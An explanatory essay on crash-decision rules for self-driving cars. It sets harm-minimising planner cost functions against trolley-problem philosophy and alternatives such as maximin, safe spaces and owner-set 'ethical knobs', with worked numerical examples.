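# Trolley problems in self-driving cars: crash decision rules and the unexpected results of telling a machine to minimise harm

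## How a self-driving car chooses a path, and when a collision cannot be avoided

A self-driving car does all the driving itself, at least in some places and conditions. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that a company runs as a taxi. Regulators call the hardware and software that do the driving an automated driving system (ADS). Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports that its cars have driven themselves more than 200 million miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026).

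Over that kind of distance, a car will sometimes face a collision that no driver could prevent. A human driver mostly acts on reflex, but a self-driving car runs software that people wrote or trained long before, so they have already influenced, intentionally or not, what the car does in the last second. Philosophers' stock example of this kind of choice is the trolley problem. An obvious instruction to give the car is "minimise harm", but its effects depend a good deal on the system that carries it out.

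### From sensors to a trajectory

The driving software repeats one loop many times a second, starting with data from the sensors. Waymo's cars use cameras to detect signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar to measure the shape of the scene with laser light, and radar to track speed, even in heavy rain, fog and dust. The software combines this data with a detailed stored map to produce a set of objects, typically with a position, a speed and a class such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Every later step depends on that set, so if the software misses an object or classifies a child as a traffic cone, the later steps will not correct the mistake.

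Next the system predicts how other road users will move, and then it plans. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) divides planning into choosing a route from start to destination, a behaviour (follow, change lane, yield) and a trajectory, which is a short path with the speed at each point on it. Crash decisions are made at the trajectory stage, where a component called the planner scores each candidate trajectory using a formula called the cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. The car steers and brakes to follow it, then repeats the process with new sensor readings.

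The Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, give about the simplest cost function that could steer a car:

$$J = C_1\sum_{i=1}^{N} e(i)^2 + C_2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}|\delta(j+1)-\delta(j)|$$

Here *e(i)* is the distance between the car and its ideal line at each of *N* moments in the near future, and *δ* is the steering angle. The total rises when the car strays from its line or steers abruptly, and the weights *C₁* and *C₂* set how much each of these counts. A large *C₂* makes the car steer gently and drift a little, while a small one keeps it close to the line with sharper steering that passengers can feel. Planners in current research have more terms but the same form. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), for example, the cost at each instant covers safety, efficiency and comfort. The planner adds up these costs over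 the period it looks ahead, then adds another cost that depends on the car's state at the end of that period.

### Weights, constraints and learned behaviour

Engineers can build a crash rule into the planner by adding a weighted term for damage to road users, which the planner trades off against everything else in the sum. Gerdes and Thornton point out that this matches consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge an act by its results. They add that it would require a great deal of information about every object nearby and some way to estimate the outcome of each possible crash, perhaps from statistics on past ones. The optimisation can also behave badly and produce abrupt or extreme commands when one penalty is far larger than the rest. This is a difficulty because it seems natural to penalise hitting a pedestrian a million times as heavily as a twitch of the steering wheel.

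The rule may instead be a hard constraint, a limit the planner must not break whatever the benefit elsewhere. The planner then considers only trajectories that hit nobody, however rough the ride. This is closer to deontology, the view that some acts are forbidden whatever they would achieve. Hard constraints can also cause problems, as Gerdes and Thornton show by simulating a car that meets an obstacle blocking its lane. When both edges of the lane are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, creating a bigger obstacle for the traffic behind. When the edges are soft constraints, which the planner is penalised for crossing but can still cross, the car goes around the obstacle through an empty oncoming lane or along the shoulder.

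In an unavoidable collision, every trajectory the car can still physically follow hits something, so no steering or braking command satisfies all the constraints. The software still has to output a command. Designers usually handle this by attaching a very large penalty to each broken constraint, so a planner that ran on absolute rules falls back on weights in exactly the situation people worry about. Gerdes and Thornton would set those weights so that the car gives top priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then any other object. They argue that a car can sort objects into these three classes far more reliably than it can forecast injuries. They accept that the ranking will sometimes give a worse result than a full calculation of harm, for instance by wrecking expensive property to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. They do not mention animals, which would presumably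 fall into the last class.

The remaining route is behaviour that the system learns from data rather than from written rules. In *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy describes a single neural network that runs from sensor input to controls. He writes that self-driving cars are "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", such as whether to go round a puddle by using an empty oncoming lane, and that training on human driving gives the system human values. This is plausible for puddles but much less so for fatal dilemmas, because ordinary driving data must contain very few of them, and what a driver does in the last half second before a crash may have little to do with anyone's values.

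Waymo relies heavily on learning too. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that nobody can simply list the variables that make a good driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that generates trajectories after training in simulation with rewards and penalties. A reward is itself a written goal, so the weighting of goals has moved from the car to the training process, and the post gives no values for it. A separate layer on board checks each proposed trajectory against hard physical limits and traffic law. Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai, whose company has a commercial interest in this design, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals who depend on one end-to-end system take on extra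 risk because even the best models hallucinate. Neither of Waymo's posts explains what the checking layer does when every available trajectory fails the check.

In practice, the three approaches mix. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey of the field, lists learning as the main planner in some systems and as a tool for tuning the cost function in others.

### A collision that braking cannot prevent

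Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with parked cars on its right and an oncoming cyclist on its left, when a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. If the system needs 0.2 s to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, the car travels 2.8 m before it starts to slow. If it then slows by 8 m/s every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, it travels another 13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 12.1 m before stopping. The car therefore needs about 15 m to stop, which is 5 m more than it has.

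With 7.2 m left for braking, the car reaches the pedestrian less than a second later at √(13.9² − 2 × 8 × 7.2) ≈ 8.8 m/s, or about 32 km/h. If it uses the same grip to steer instead, it can shift roughly 1.1 m to the left before it reaches the pedestrian, enough to miss someone at the edge of its path. But steering that hard leaves no grip for braking, so the car crosses towards the cyclist at close to 50 km/h.

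A planner can compare the two options by expected harm, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the injury or damage it would cause. Under the harm-minimisation rule, the planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. Braking is certain to hit the pedestrian, with severity *S*₁. Swerving hits the cyclist with probability *p* and severity *S*₂. The car therefore swerves whenever *p* is less than *S*₁/*S*₂. With invented severities of 4 for the pedestrian and 10 for the cyclist, the car swerves when the cyclist's chance of being hit is 39% and brakes when it is 41%. Someone has to set the severity values, and the car has to estimate *p* from sensor data in a fraction of a second.

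The ranking that Gerdes and Thornton propose does not settle this case, because pedestrians and cyclists share the top class. If the cyclist were replaced by an oncoming car, then under the ranking the self-driving car should swerve into that car, even if a head-on crash at that speed would hurt more people.

Whether a collision is unavoidable also depends on how far back the analysis begins. At 40 km/h the same car stops in 9.9 m, just short of the pedestrian. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* describes a planner designed to allow for people hidden behind parked cars. Such a planner might have slowed the car earlier, which would have been an ordinary trade-off between safety and efficiency, not a dilemma.

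### The trolley problem and the tunnel problem

The trolley problem started as a side argument in a debate about abortion. Catholic writers relied on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm he foresees but does not intend, even where intending it would be wrong. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the British philosopher Philippa Foot tested the doctrine on two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. In the second, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent man and has him executed. In both cases, one death would save five people. Foot assumed that nearly everyone would tell the driver to steer towards the one man but would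 be horrified if the judge framed the innocent man, and she asked why the two cases differ.

Under the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because the driver does not need the man on the track to die, whereas the judge's plan fails unless his victim dies. The driver would be glad if the man found a foothold at the side of the tunnel and survived. Foot once found this explanation conclusive but came to prefer another, based on the difference between negative duties to refrain from injuring others and positive duties to bring them aid. Negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one person in order to aid others, which the reasoning in the driver's case does not justify.

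The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name. In her 1976 version, quoted in *The Trolley Problem* (edited by Hallvard Lillehammer), she asks why Edward, the driver, may turn the trolley to save five people when David, a surgeon, may not cut up one healthy person to save five. She later replaced the driver with a bystander at the switch. This case is a problem for Foot's account, because a bystander who does nothing has injured nobody, yet many people think he may throw the switch.

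So Foot considered the tram the easy case of the two. A car that will injure someone on every path is in roughly the same position as her driver, and her verdict on him is close to the harm-minimisation rule. But her case needed only a simple headcount, so she didn't have to say how a broken leg compares with a one-in-ten chance of death, which is the sort of comparison that *S*₁ and *S*₂ require.

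Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, designed his tunnel problem for self-driving cars. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), he asks the reader to imagine riding in one along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child runs out, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

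Millar uses the case to ask who should decide what the car does, and he does not think there is a correct answer to the case itself. He argues that for the passenger it is an end-of-life decision. Doctors are expected to leave such decisions to the patient, and imposing one is considered paternalistic. In Millar's view, an engineer who fixes the outcome for every buyer is paternalistic in the same way. Some passengers would die to save the child, and a committed animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to save a deer. Millar concedes that a car cannot ask its owner about everything, and he wants designers to seek consent in proportion to what is at stake. The comparison with medicine is weaker than he suggests, because a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a passenger who tells the car to drive straight on is deciding about the child's.

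### Side effects

For machines with goals, a side effect is harm that the stated goal does not mention and so does not count. The cost function described earlier penalises a car for leaving its line and for turning the wheel sharply. If a dog lies asleep on that line, driving round it adds a penalty and driving over it adds none, so the car drives over the dog because the formula has no term for it. In Foot's discussion of side effects, by contrast, the tram driver foresees the man's death and weighs it before he steers. A planner cannot weigh a harm that its cost function leaves out, and an instruction to "minimise harm" has the same gap for anything missing from its list of who and what can be harmed. The harm left out can also be to people. Gerdes and Thornton note that a car might escape its own accident by a move that makes a crash unavoidable for other vehicles, and a rule that covers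 only the car's own collisions would not count that crash. They suggest communication between vehicles and better constraints as a cure. Even the minimal risk manoeuvre, the built-in routine that brings a car to a safe stop after a fault or a crash, has gone wrong on real streets. A longer and more exact list of harms is not a sure remedy either, since a planner that scores injuries finely enough will steer towards the motorcyclist who wears a helmet.

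## Thought experiments on the rule "minimise harm"

Before a planner can minimise harm, somebody has to turn harm into a number. The transport researcher Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, gave what he called a primitive form of the formula. For a trajectory *X*,

$$f(X)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)\,P(x\mid X)$$

Here *x* is one possible outcome of taking that trajectory (a dented door, a broken leg, a death), *s(x)* is its severity and *P(x | X)* is its probability. Under the harm-minimisation rule, the sum covers everyone the crash could affect, inside or outside the car, and the planner chooses the trajectory with the smallest *f*. Goodall thought that estimating the probabilities was the hardest part technically and that assigning severities was the hardest part morally, because it means putting death, injury and vehicle damage on a single scale.

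### The case for the rule

*Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) describes a self-driving car carrying you along a narrow cliff road when a school bus with 28 children comes round the corner, partly in your lane. The car can brake and hit the bus, or drive off the cliff and kill you. A collision would put 30 people at risk, including you and the bus driver. If each has a one in three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 10, against exactly one for the cliff, so a car that minimises expected deaths drives off the cliff. It would do the same whenever the average risk of death in the collision exceeded one in 30. If the bus were instead a car with five people in it and each person's risk were one in ten, the expected number of deaths in a collision would be 0.6, and your car would stay on the road.

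The rule gives everyone equal weight, so the person who bought the car counts no more than a stranger's child. If severity means deaths and the estimates are sound, no other rule leads to fewer deaths over a long run of such crashes. The rule also always produces an answer. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* points out that a car designed only to avoid crashes, with no ranking of harms, has no way to choose once every trajectory hurts someone. A flat prohibition on harm can also leave a car unable to act. Goodall considers a car that literally follows the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. The car could not brake hard to avoid a collision, because hard braking can give its passengers whiplash, and it might not even leave the driveway.

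Another argument for the rule is based only on self-interest. Hübner and White (2018) describe it in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* to reject it. Nobody knows which position they will occupy in a future crash. Someone equally likely to be any of the 30 people in Lin's example has a one in 30 chance of dying if the car drives off the cliff and a one in three chance if it hits the bus. On this argument, even someone who cares only about staying alive should want every car to follow the rule.

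### The helmet case

Suppose the car has to swerve into one of two motorcyclists, and only one of them is wearing a helmet. Goodall mentions this case briefly and Lin develops it. Say the helmeted rider would have a 0.10 chance of dying and the other rider 0.20 (both figures are invented), with everything else equal. A car that minimises harm will hit the helmeted rider, and it will do the same in every such case. Even with no bug in the software and no error in the arithmetic, the rule makes the rider a target for taking a sensible precaution.

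Lin objects that this penalises people for responsible behaviour and may lead some riders to ride without helmets. Reason's *Applied Philosophy* explains that the second effect should worry somebody who cares only about total harm, because a rider without a helmet is more likely to be hurt in other, far more common accidents.

Under the invented risks, the rule could stop saving lives if even a small share of riders gave up their helmets. Over 100 forced choices, a car that always hits the helmeted rider causes 10 expected deaths, five fewer than a car that chooses at random with equal odds. But each ordinary crash in which a rider has given up the helmet adds 0.10 expected deaths, so 50 of those crashes cancel the gain. If ordinary motorcycle crashes outnumber forced choices by 1,000 to one, 100 forced choices correspond to 100,000 ordinary crashes, and 50 is one in every 2,000 of them.

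A rider who worked out the odds would keep his helmet on. If the other rider has no helmet, taking his own off gains him nothing. With it on, he is certain to be hit and has a 0.10 chance of dying; with it off, the car is equally likely to hit either rider, so his risk is half of 0.20, which is also 0.10. If the other rider has a helmet, taking his own off lowers his risk from 0.05 to zero. But in every ordinary crash, it raises his risk by 0.10. Going without a helmet would lower his overall risk only if forced choices against helmeted riders were more than twice as common as ordinary crashes, which is absurd. The incentive argument therefore needs some riders to react to the idea of being a target rather than to the odds. That is quite possible, since one rider in 2,000 would be enough, but neither Lin nor Reason offers evidence that it would happen.

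A defender of the rule can reply that the designers should count these effects, since they are choosing a policy for a whole fleet, well before any crash, and a policy that causes deaths elsewhere does not minimise harm. This corrects the arithmetic, but it makes the rule depend on a forecast of how riders will behave, and it can produce a worse result. Suppose the designers expected that hitting the *unhelmeted* rider would persuade others to wear helmets. Over 100 forced choices, that policy causes five more deaths than a coin toss, and it prevents as many once 50 ordinary crashes involve a rider who put on a helmet because of it. Beyond that point, minimising total harm means steering at the person more likely to die. Some people would accept this result on the ground that the unhelmeted rider was reckless, but as Lin notes, they are then arguing about what people deserve, not about harm.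 If riders ignored the policy altogether, the car would go back to hitting the helmeted rider, and the original unfairness would remain.

Another reply is to let chance decide. In *Robohub's Autonomous car poll* (2014), 45% of respondents wanted the car only to brake, leaving to luck which rider it hit, and 3% wanted a random number generator to decide. Another 30% thought the car should not be able to detect helmets, and only 2% wanted it to hit the helmeted rider. But when the poll asked for a general rule, 52% favoured minimising overall harm to pedestrians and passengers. The respondents were self-selected readers of a robotics website, so the percentages don't measure public opinion, but they suggest that people can support the rule while disliking its consequences.

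Randomising removes both the target and the incentive, but in the example it leads to five more deaths per 100 choices. Lin finds it troubling because the car would choose between lives without deliberation when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome. He also argued, in a WIRED article that Robohub quotes, that a manufacturer might be legally liable if its car had information that could have saved a life and didn't use it. To avoid that risk, the car might have to avoid collecting the information at all. The larger difficulty is deciding when to randomise, since few people would want the car to choose at random between hitting one pedestrian and hitting ten. Somebody therefore has to list the differences that the car must ignore, and helmet use is only one candidate.

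### Safer cars and safer people

The same reasoning applies to any feature that helps a person survive. Goodall notes that if designers measured harm in dollars, the car would hit the cheaper of two vehicles, and if injury were likely, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. Lin contrasts a Volvo SUV with a Ford Pinto, an old model known for exploding on impact. A car that puts other people first should hit the Volvo, while one that puts its own occupants first should hit the lightest thing available, such as a Mini Cooper or a motorcycle. Lin argues that either way, crash optimisation looks a lot like a targeting algorithm, and that Volvo owners would bear the burden through no fault of their own. Sales of safe cars might fall as a result.

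*Can You Crash An Autonomous Car Ethically?* (Nusca, 2016) gives an example that seems more realistic. A couch falls off a lorry on a busy freeway, and another lorry close behind the car makes braking dangerous. On the car's left is an SUV that could probably take the impact, and on its right is a sedan that might not. In the Robohub poll, 20% said that a car forced to choose should hit an SUV rather than a compact car, ten times the share who would hit the helmeted rider, although the logic is the same. Robohub explains that neither driver has done anything wrong by owning one vehicle or the other, whereas the helmeted rider has some moral claim over the unhelmeted one. If that explanation is right, as it may be, people are judging these cases by something that a calculation of total harm leaves out.

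The rule gives stranger results when the two vehicles are the same. Goodall quotes Leonard Evans's analysis of fatal American crashes, which compared the drivers in a collision. A woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver is twice as likely to die as a sober one. A planner that could detect these differences would steer at the man, the 20-year-old and the sober driver. Goodall expects that many people would find this disturbing.

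The choice of unit can also change whom the car hits. Suppose the 20-year-old has a 0.05 chance of dying and the 70-year-old 0.15, which keeps Evans's ratio. If severity is measured in deaths, the car hits the 20-year-old. If it is measured in years of life lost, with 60 years left for the younger driver and 15 for the older, the expected losses are 0.05 × 60 = 3 years and 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 years, so the car hits the 70-year-old. Both versions minimise harm, and the instruction doesn't specify which an engineer should use. The second also discriminates by age. Lin points out that the professional code of the IEEE, the main engineers' association, commits its members to treat people fairly regardless of age.

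In an essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, John Danaher discusses the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu's complaint that the calculation treats people as "featureless and identical 'human units'" and so misses discrimination. Giving the planner more facts about each person is the obvious remedy, but it also gives the planner more grounds for singling people out, as Evans's figures show.

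People can also exploit the rule. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, imagines a driver who plays "chicken" with a self-driving car by driving straight at it on the wrong side of the road. If a head-on crash would cause 1.2 units of expected harm and swerving into a ditch would cause 0.3, all to the car's own passengers, the car will swerve for every driver who tries this. The Ethics Centre suggests counting harm to a lawbreaker for less. That would protect the passengers from such drivers, but harm to a child who runs across against the lights would also count for less. In the Robohub poll, 70% rejected a rule of always hitting whoever was breaking traffic law.

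### Adding constraints

Hübner and White want to keep harm minimisation but constrain it. They distinguish people involved in the impending crash from those who are not. Suppose two pedestrians have stepped into the road, a third is standing on the pavement, and anyone the car hits has a 0.5 chance of dying. Driving on would result in 1.0 expected deaths and mounting the pavement in 0.5, so a car following the unconstrained rule would steer at the bystander. A constraint protecting uninvolved people would exclude that trajectory before the planner calculated expected deaths.

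One objection to the harm-minimisation rule targets the argument that self-interested people would choose it if they didn't know how it would affect them. The philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery", in which a computer picks a healthy person at random to be killed so that doctors can use the organs to save two or more patients. People who don't know their future health would have better odds of survival with the lottery than without it. If ignorance and self-interest justify the harm-minimisation rule, they seem to justify the lottery too, and hardly anyone accepts the lottery. This is a serious problem for the self-interest argument, but less of one for someone who supports the rule only on the road, where, unlike in a hospital, everyone is already exposed to some danger by taking part.

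The constraint protects the bystander on the pavement, but it does little for the helmeted motorcyclist. Both riders are in neighbouring lanes and neither caused the emergency, so the constraint allows both swerves or forbids both. If it forbids both and going straight would also kill somebody, the planner has no permitted option and has to fall back on weights. Robinson, Smyth and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, ask whether a pedestrian on the pavement counts as involved from the start or only when the car decides to swerve. They add that braking in lane can look like a refusal to choose, but is also a policy that somebody has to justify.

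Designers could help the helmeted rider more directly by forbidding the planner to use information about helmets, age, sex or car model. Like the coin toss, this would sacrifice lives that the car could have saved by using this information. The list of forbidden facts would also have to be complete, because a planner that does not know another car's model can still measure its size, which is a fair guide to how well the people inside will survive.

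### A weight of zero

So far everyone in the examples has at least been in the sum. Now suppose a dog is standing in the lane, and the designers gave severities to people and vehicles but none to animals. Let one unit of harm equal one human death, and let a hard stop cost 0.002 units, mostly from the risk that the vehicle behind runs into the car. If the car drives on, it has a 0.9 chance of hitting the dog. With *w* as the dog's weight, driving on costs 0.9*w* and stopping costs 0.002. The car stops only if

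$$0.9w>0.002,\qquad\text{that is, if } w>0.0022$$

The car drives on when *w* is zero, but it would make the opposite choice if its designer valued a dog's life at even one four-hundredth of a human life (0.0025).

A weight of zero is different in kind from a very small one. If a dog counts for 0.0001, the car will at least brake when braking does almost no harm. At zero, the car will hit the dog to avoid any harm at all. With an empty road behind, stopping might cause the passenger only slight discomfort, worth a millionth of a unit, and the car still wouldn't brake. Most people who leave animals off a list of harms surely mean only that people come first, which is a much weaker rule than the one they have written.

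If a rule counts only harm to people, an animal's safety depends on how badly hitting it could hurt the passengers. Robinson and colleagues observe that hitting a moose has very different consequences for safety from hitting a rabbit. If a collision with a large deer would do 0.01 units of harm to the people in the car, driving on counts as 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 units of harm and the car brakes, even though harm to the deer counts for nothing. Hitting a small dog would not hurt the passengers, so the calculation adds no harm for hitting it.

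Lin leaves open the question of which animals a designer should program a car to avoid. He writes that it may be safer to run over a squirrel than to swerve violently around it, while pet dogs and cats have "special places in our hearts". He insists that engineers cannot find the right weight for each animal by measurement, and that people have to decide it. Waymo has used the term "damage score" for a value that its perception system assigns to an object, so numbers of roughly this kind exist outside philosophy.

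The rule can also leave people out, as Gerdes and Thornton warned. In an example from Lin, a self-driving car is waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it, and a pickup truck is about to hit it from behind. The car turns right to avoid the collision. This spares its passenger whiplash, but the truck continues through the junction and kills two of the children. Lin thinks that if the programmer foresaw this result, it could resemble premeditated homicide, and if she didn't, it could be gross negligence.

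Listing more classes helps only with the classes that somebody remembers. Goodall considers the general project of adding rules "somewhat futile", because vehicles keep encountering new situations, freak accidents and new road designs. He proposes that the car should brake and evade in any situation the rules don't cover. But the car can't detect that a class is missing, because the software calculates harm as if the dog were empty road and still returns a valid minimum.

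Designers could instead give every unrecognised object a small positive weight. At 0.01, the car would brake hard for the dog, because the expected harm of hitting it (0.009) exceeds that of braking (0.002). It would also brake hard for every plastic bag it failed to recognise, and doing so 500 times would cause one expected human death. The default weight reduces expected harm overall only if animals make up more than about 22% of unrecognised objects, so its value depends on how well the car recognises things.

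### Errors in the estimates

Suppose the software assigns a 60% chance to an object being a bag and 40% to its being a dog, and that dogs now have a weight of 0.01. A planner that receives only the likelier label treats the object as a bag and drives on. One that receives both probabilities calculates an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0036 for driving on, which is more than the 0.002 for braking, so it brakes. Passing on the uncertainty is better, and the planner Goodall describes does account for its confidence in its estimates, but this does not help when the software is confident and wrong.

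Errors of severity are harder to notice. Suppose two riders would each have a 0.15 chance of dying if hit, and the software's estimate for each is too high or too low by 0.05, at random and independently. The planner picks the lower estimate, which is 0.10 in three cases out of four and 0.20 in the fourth. That averages 0.125, although the true risk is always 0.15. The planner underestimates the harm on average because an option is more likely to be chosen when its harm has been underestimated.

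A consistent error is worse than a random one. Suppose riders in padded jackets are no safer than anyone else, but the software rates them 0.01 safer. In 100 choices between a padded rider and an unpadded one, it would send the car at the padded rider every time. Better sensors would reduce the random errors but might not remove this one. Designers could treat differences below, say, 0.02 as ties and choose at random, which would split the 100 collisions about evenly. However, this would give up some real reductions in harm, and a bias of 0.03 would still exceed the margin.

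### How often any of this would matter

Lin compares such cases to an experiment that sends spiders into orbit to see how they spin webs without gravity. The experiment is valid even though spiders do not live in space, because its purpose is to isolate one variable. The helmet case does the same. A car that applied that formula to those two riders and their risks would hit the helmeted one, and this is true even if no car ever faces the choice.

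For the same reason, the case doesn't show how often such choices arise. The 100 forced choices that save the five lives might take a week or a century to occur. Nusca quotes Lin as saying that people hate the trolley problem "because it's so fake". According to Hölzer, an ethicist at Hamburg University of Technology, the literature on self-driving cars still concentrates on how to distribute unavoidable harm, but the amount written about a dilemma doesn't show how often cars face it. The omitted animal is probably a much more common problem than the two motorcyclists, since it requires only one animal in the road. Lin cites an estimate that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States.

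## Rival principles and the case against trolley problems

The harm-minimisation rule lets a planner sacrifice anyone if injuring them lowers the total harm. Philosophers who find this unacceptable have proposed other rules for the same crashes. Some other philosophers, and many engineers, think it was a mistake to start from such crashes.

### Refusing to rank people

Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. For a car, this suggests a rule that doesn't weigh how severe the injuries would be or count how many people would be hurt. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) states such a rule in legal terms, under which the car owes each road user a separate duty of care and may not breach its duty to one to get a better result for another or for society.

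Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes a case that shows the appeal of such a rule. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the self-driving car brakes, he will slide into the crowd and kill people. If it accelerates into him, it will kill him but deflect the skid, sparing the crowd. A car that minimises harm has to run him down. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake instead, because doing harm is different from allowing it. Most people would probably agree.

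The doctrine of double effect also forbids ramming the motorcyclist. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025) lists its four conditions for an act with a bad side effect: the act itself must be good or neutral, the agent must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good, and there must be a proportionate reason. Ramming the motorcyclist fails the third condition, because the collision is the means of saving the crowd. But the doctrine offers little protection to the helmeted rider in the earlier example. Hitting him is not a means to anything, since the car would do just as well if his lane were empty. Only the proportionality condition could protect him, and judging that requires comparing the two riders' risks.

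Refusing to rank harms is hardest to defend when the harms are very unequal. Suppose a child runs into the lane and the car could miss her by scraping the door of an oncoming car. D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, whatever its severity, so that the software never has to weigh injuries. Under their principles, the car would brake in its lane and hit the child. They concede that these principles "do not guarantee optimal outcomes".

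### Protecting whoever would be worst off

The American philosopher John Rawls asked what rules people would accept if they had to choose them without knowing who they would turn out to be. Derek Leben applied the idea to crashes in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates everyone's chance of survival under each action, then picks the action whose lowest chance is highest:

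$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\,\min_{i}\,p_i(a)$$

Here *pᵢ(a)* is person *i*'s probability of surviving action *a*. This procedure is called maximin. It is attractive because designers could defend it to the person it treats worst, since every other action would have left somebody with an even lower chance of survival.

Supporters of harm minimisation also ask what people would choose if they didn't know their position, but maximin can give the opposite result. In Lin's cliff-road example, driving off the cliff leaves you no chance of survival, while hitting the school bus leaves all 30 people with a two in three chance. Leben's car therefore hits the bus, although this raises the expected deaths from one to 10. Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that self-interested people who don't know their position would choose maximin, but here that choice would make each of them ten times as likely to die.

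Headcounts matter only when the lowest chances of survival are equal. If one path will certainly kill five people and the other will certainly kill one, the lowest chance is zero either way. Leben then compares the next-lowest chances, which favours saving the five. But if one pedestrian would have a 0.50 chance of surviving and ten others would each have a 0.51 chance, the car hits the ten, even though the expected deaths are 4.9 rather than 0.5. An error of 0.02 in a single estimate would reverse the choice. Keeling doubts that a car could even be certain how many people are involved.

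Maximin also directs the car at the helmeted motorcyclist, because his chance of surviving a collision is 0.90 and the other rider's is 0.80. Animals are a worse problem. The formula has no weights, so an animal counts either as much as a person or not at all. The car ignores a squirrel if designers leave it out of the calculation, but if they include it with a 0.05 chance of survival, the car will swerve to save it even when swerving leaves the passenger only a 0.10 chance.

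### Counting who broke the rules

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines seven adults waiting to cross a British road. One runs and gets clear of the approaching car's lane. Five follow too late to get clear, and the seventh stays on the pavement. The car cannot stop in time. It can brake and hit the five, swerve right and hit the first runner, or swerve left and hit the person who waited. Each swerve would hit one person, so the two are equal by headcount, yet driving onto the pavement seems plainly worse.

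One explanation is that the five are at fault because they put themselves in danger. If cars swerve to save the larger group, five careless people can get a careful one killed. Lawlor finds this explanation plausible for the single case but doesn't want to program cars to follow it, because a gust of wind might have blown the people into the road, and a car can hardly tell. In another of his cases, a motorcyclist with a passenger jumps a red light, and the car can avoid them only by hitting a cyclist who has done nothing wrong. The motorcyclist is at fault but her passenger isn't, and the car can't hit one without the other.

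Lawlor therefore bases protection on where people are rather than on who is at fault. Pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands are "safe spaces", and so is anywhere else a person is entitled to be, including the far side of an empty road. A car may not enter a safe space if that would put somebody there at more than negligible risk. The software doesn't have to judge blame, but a toddler who wanders into the lane gets no more protection than a reckless adult. The rule also covers only people, so it wouldn't stop a car from swerving into a dog tied up outside a shop to avoid a pedestrian.

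### Putting the occupants first

In October 2016, the magazine Car and Driver quoted Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, as saying that a self-driving car should save the people inside it. He reasoned that the car is fairly certain to protect its occupants if it tries, but that the fate of anyone it spares outside is uncertain. After hostile headlines, the parent company, Daimler, said that it had made no decision in favour of occupants and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives. The Freewheeling blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* mentions Mercedes-Benz while suggesting that companies dismiss dilemmas partly because candour about them would be a public-relations nightmare.

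Lawlor has a better argument for the occupants. Suppose five pedestrians run in front of a car on a mountain road, and the car can miss them by driving off the cliff with its passenger. She isn't driving, has broken no rule and is entitled to be where she is, so Lawlor treats the inside of the car as a safe space. The car therefore may not sacrifice her, but it also may not save her by steering at somebody on the pavement, as strict priority for occupants would require. Under strict priority, the car would hit a pedestrian even to spare its passenger a bruise, and it is hard to find anyone who defends that.

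### Letting the owner choose

In 2017, the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob", a dial that the passenger sets anywhere from altruistic, through impartial, to egoistic. The setting determines how the car weighs its passengers' lives against other people's. The passenger therefore makes the choice and bears much of the responsibility for it, roughly as a human driver does. The proposal also allows for the moral disagreement that worried Millar.

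Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had argued in 2016 that giving owners this choice would leave everyone worse off, because it creates a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an egoistic setting lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by one in a million but adds two in a million to the combined risk of everyone else (both figures are invented). Each owner is safer with the egoistic setting, whatever the others choose. But if they all choose it, each owner's risk rises on average by one in a million, because the other cars add two in a million and the owner's own setting removes only one. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the state to impose a single setting that minimises harm for everybody.

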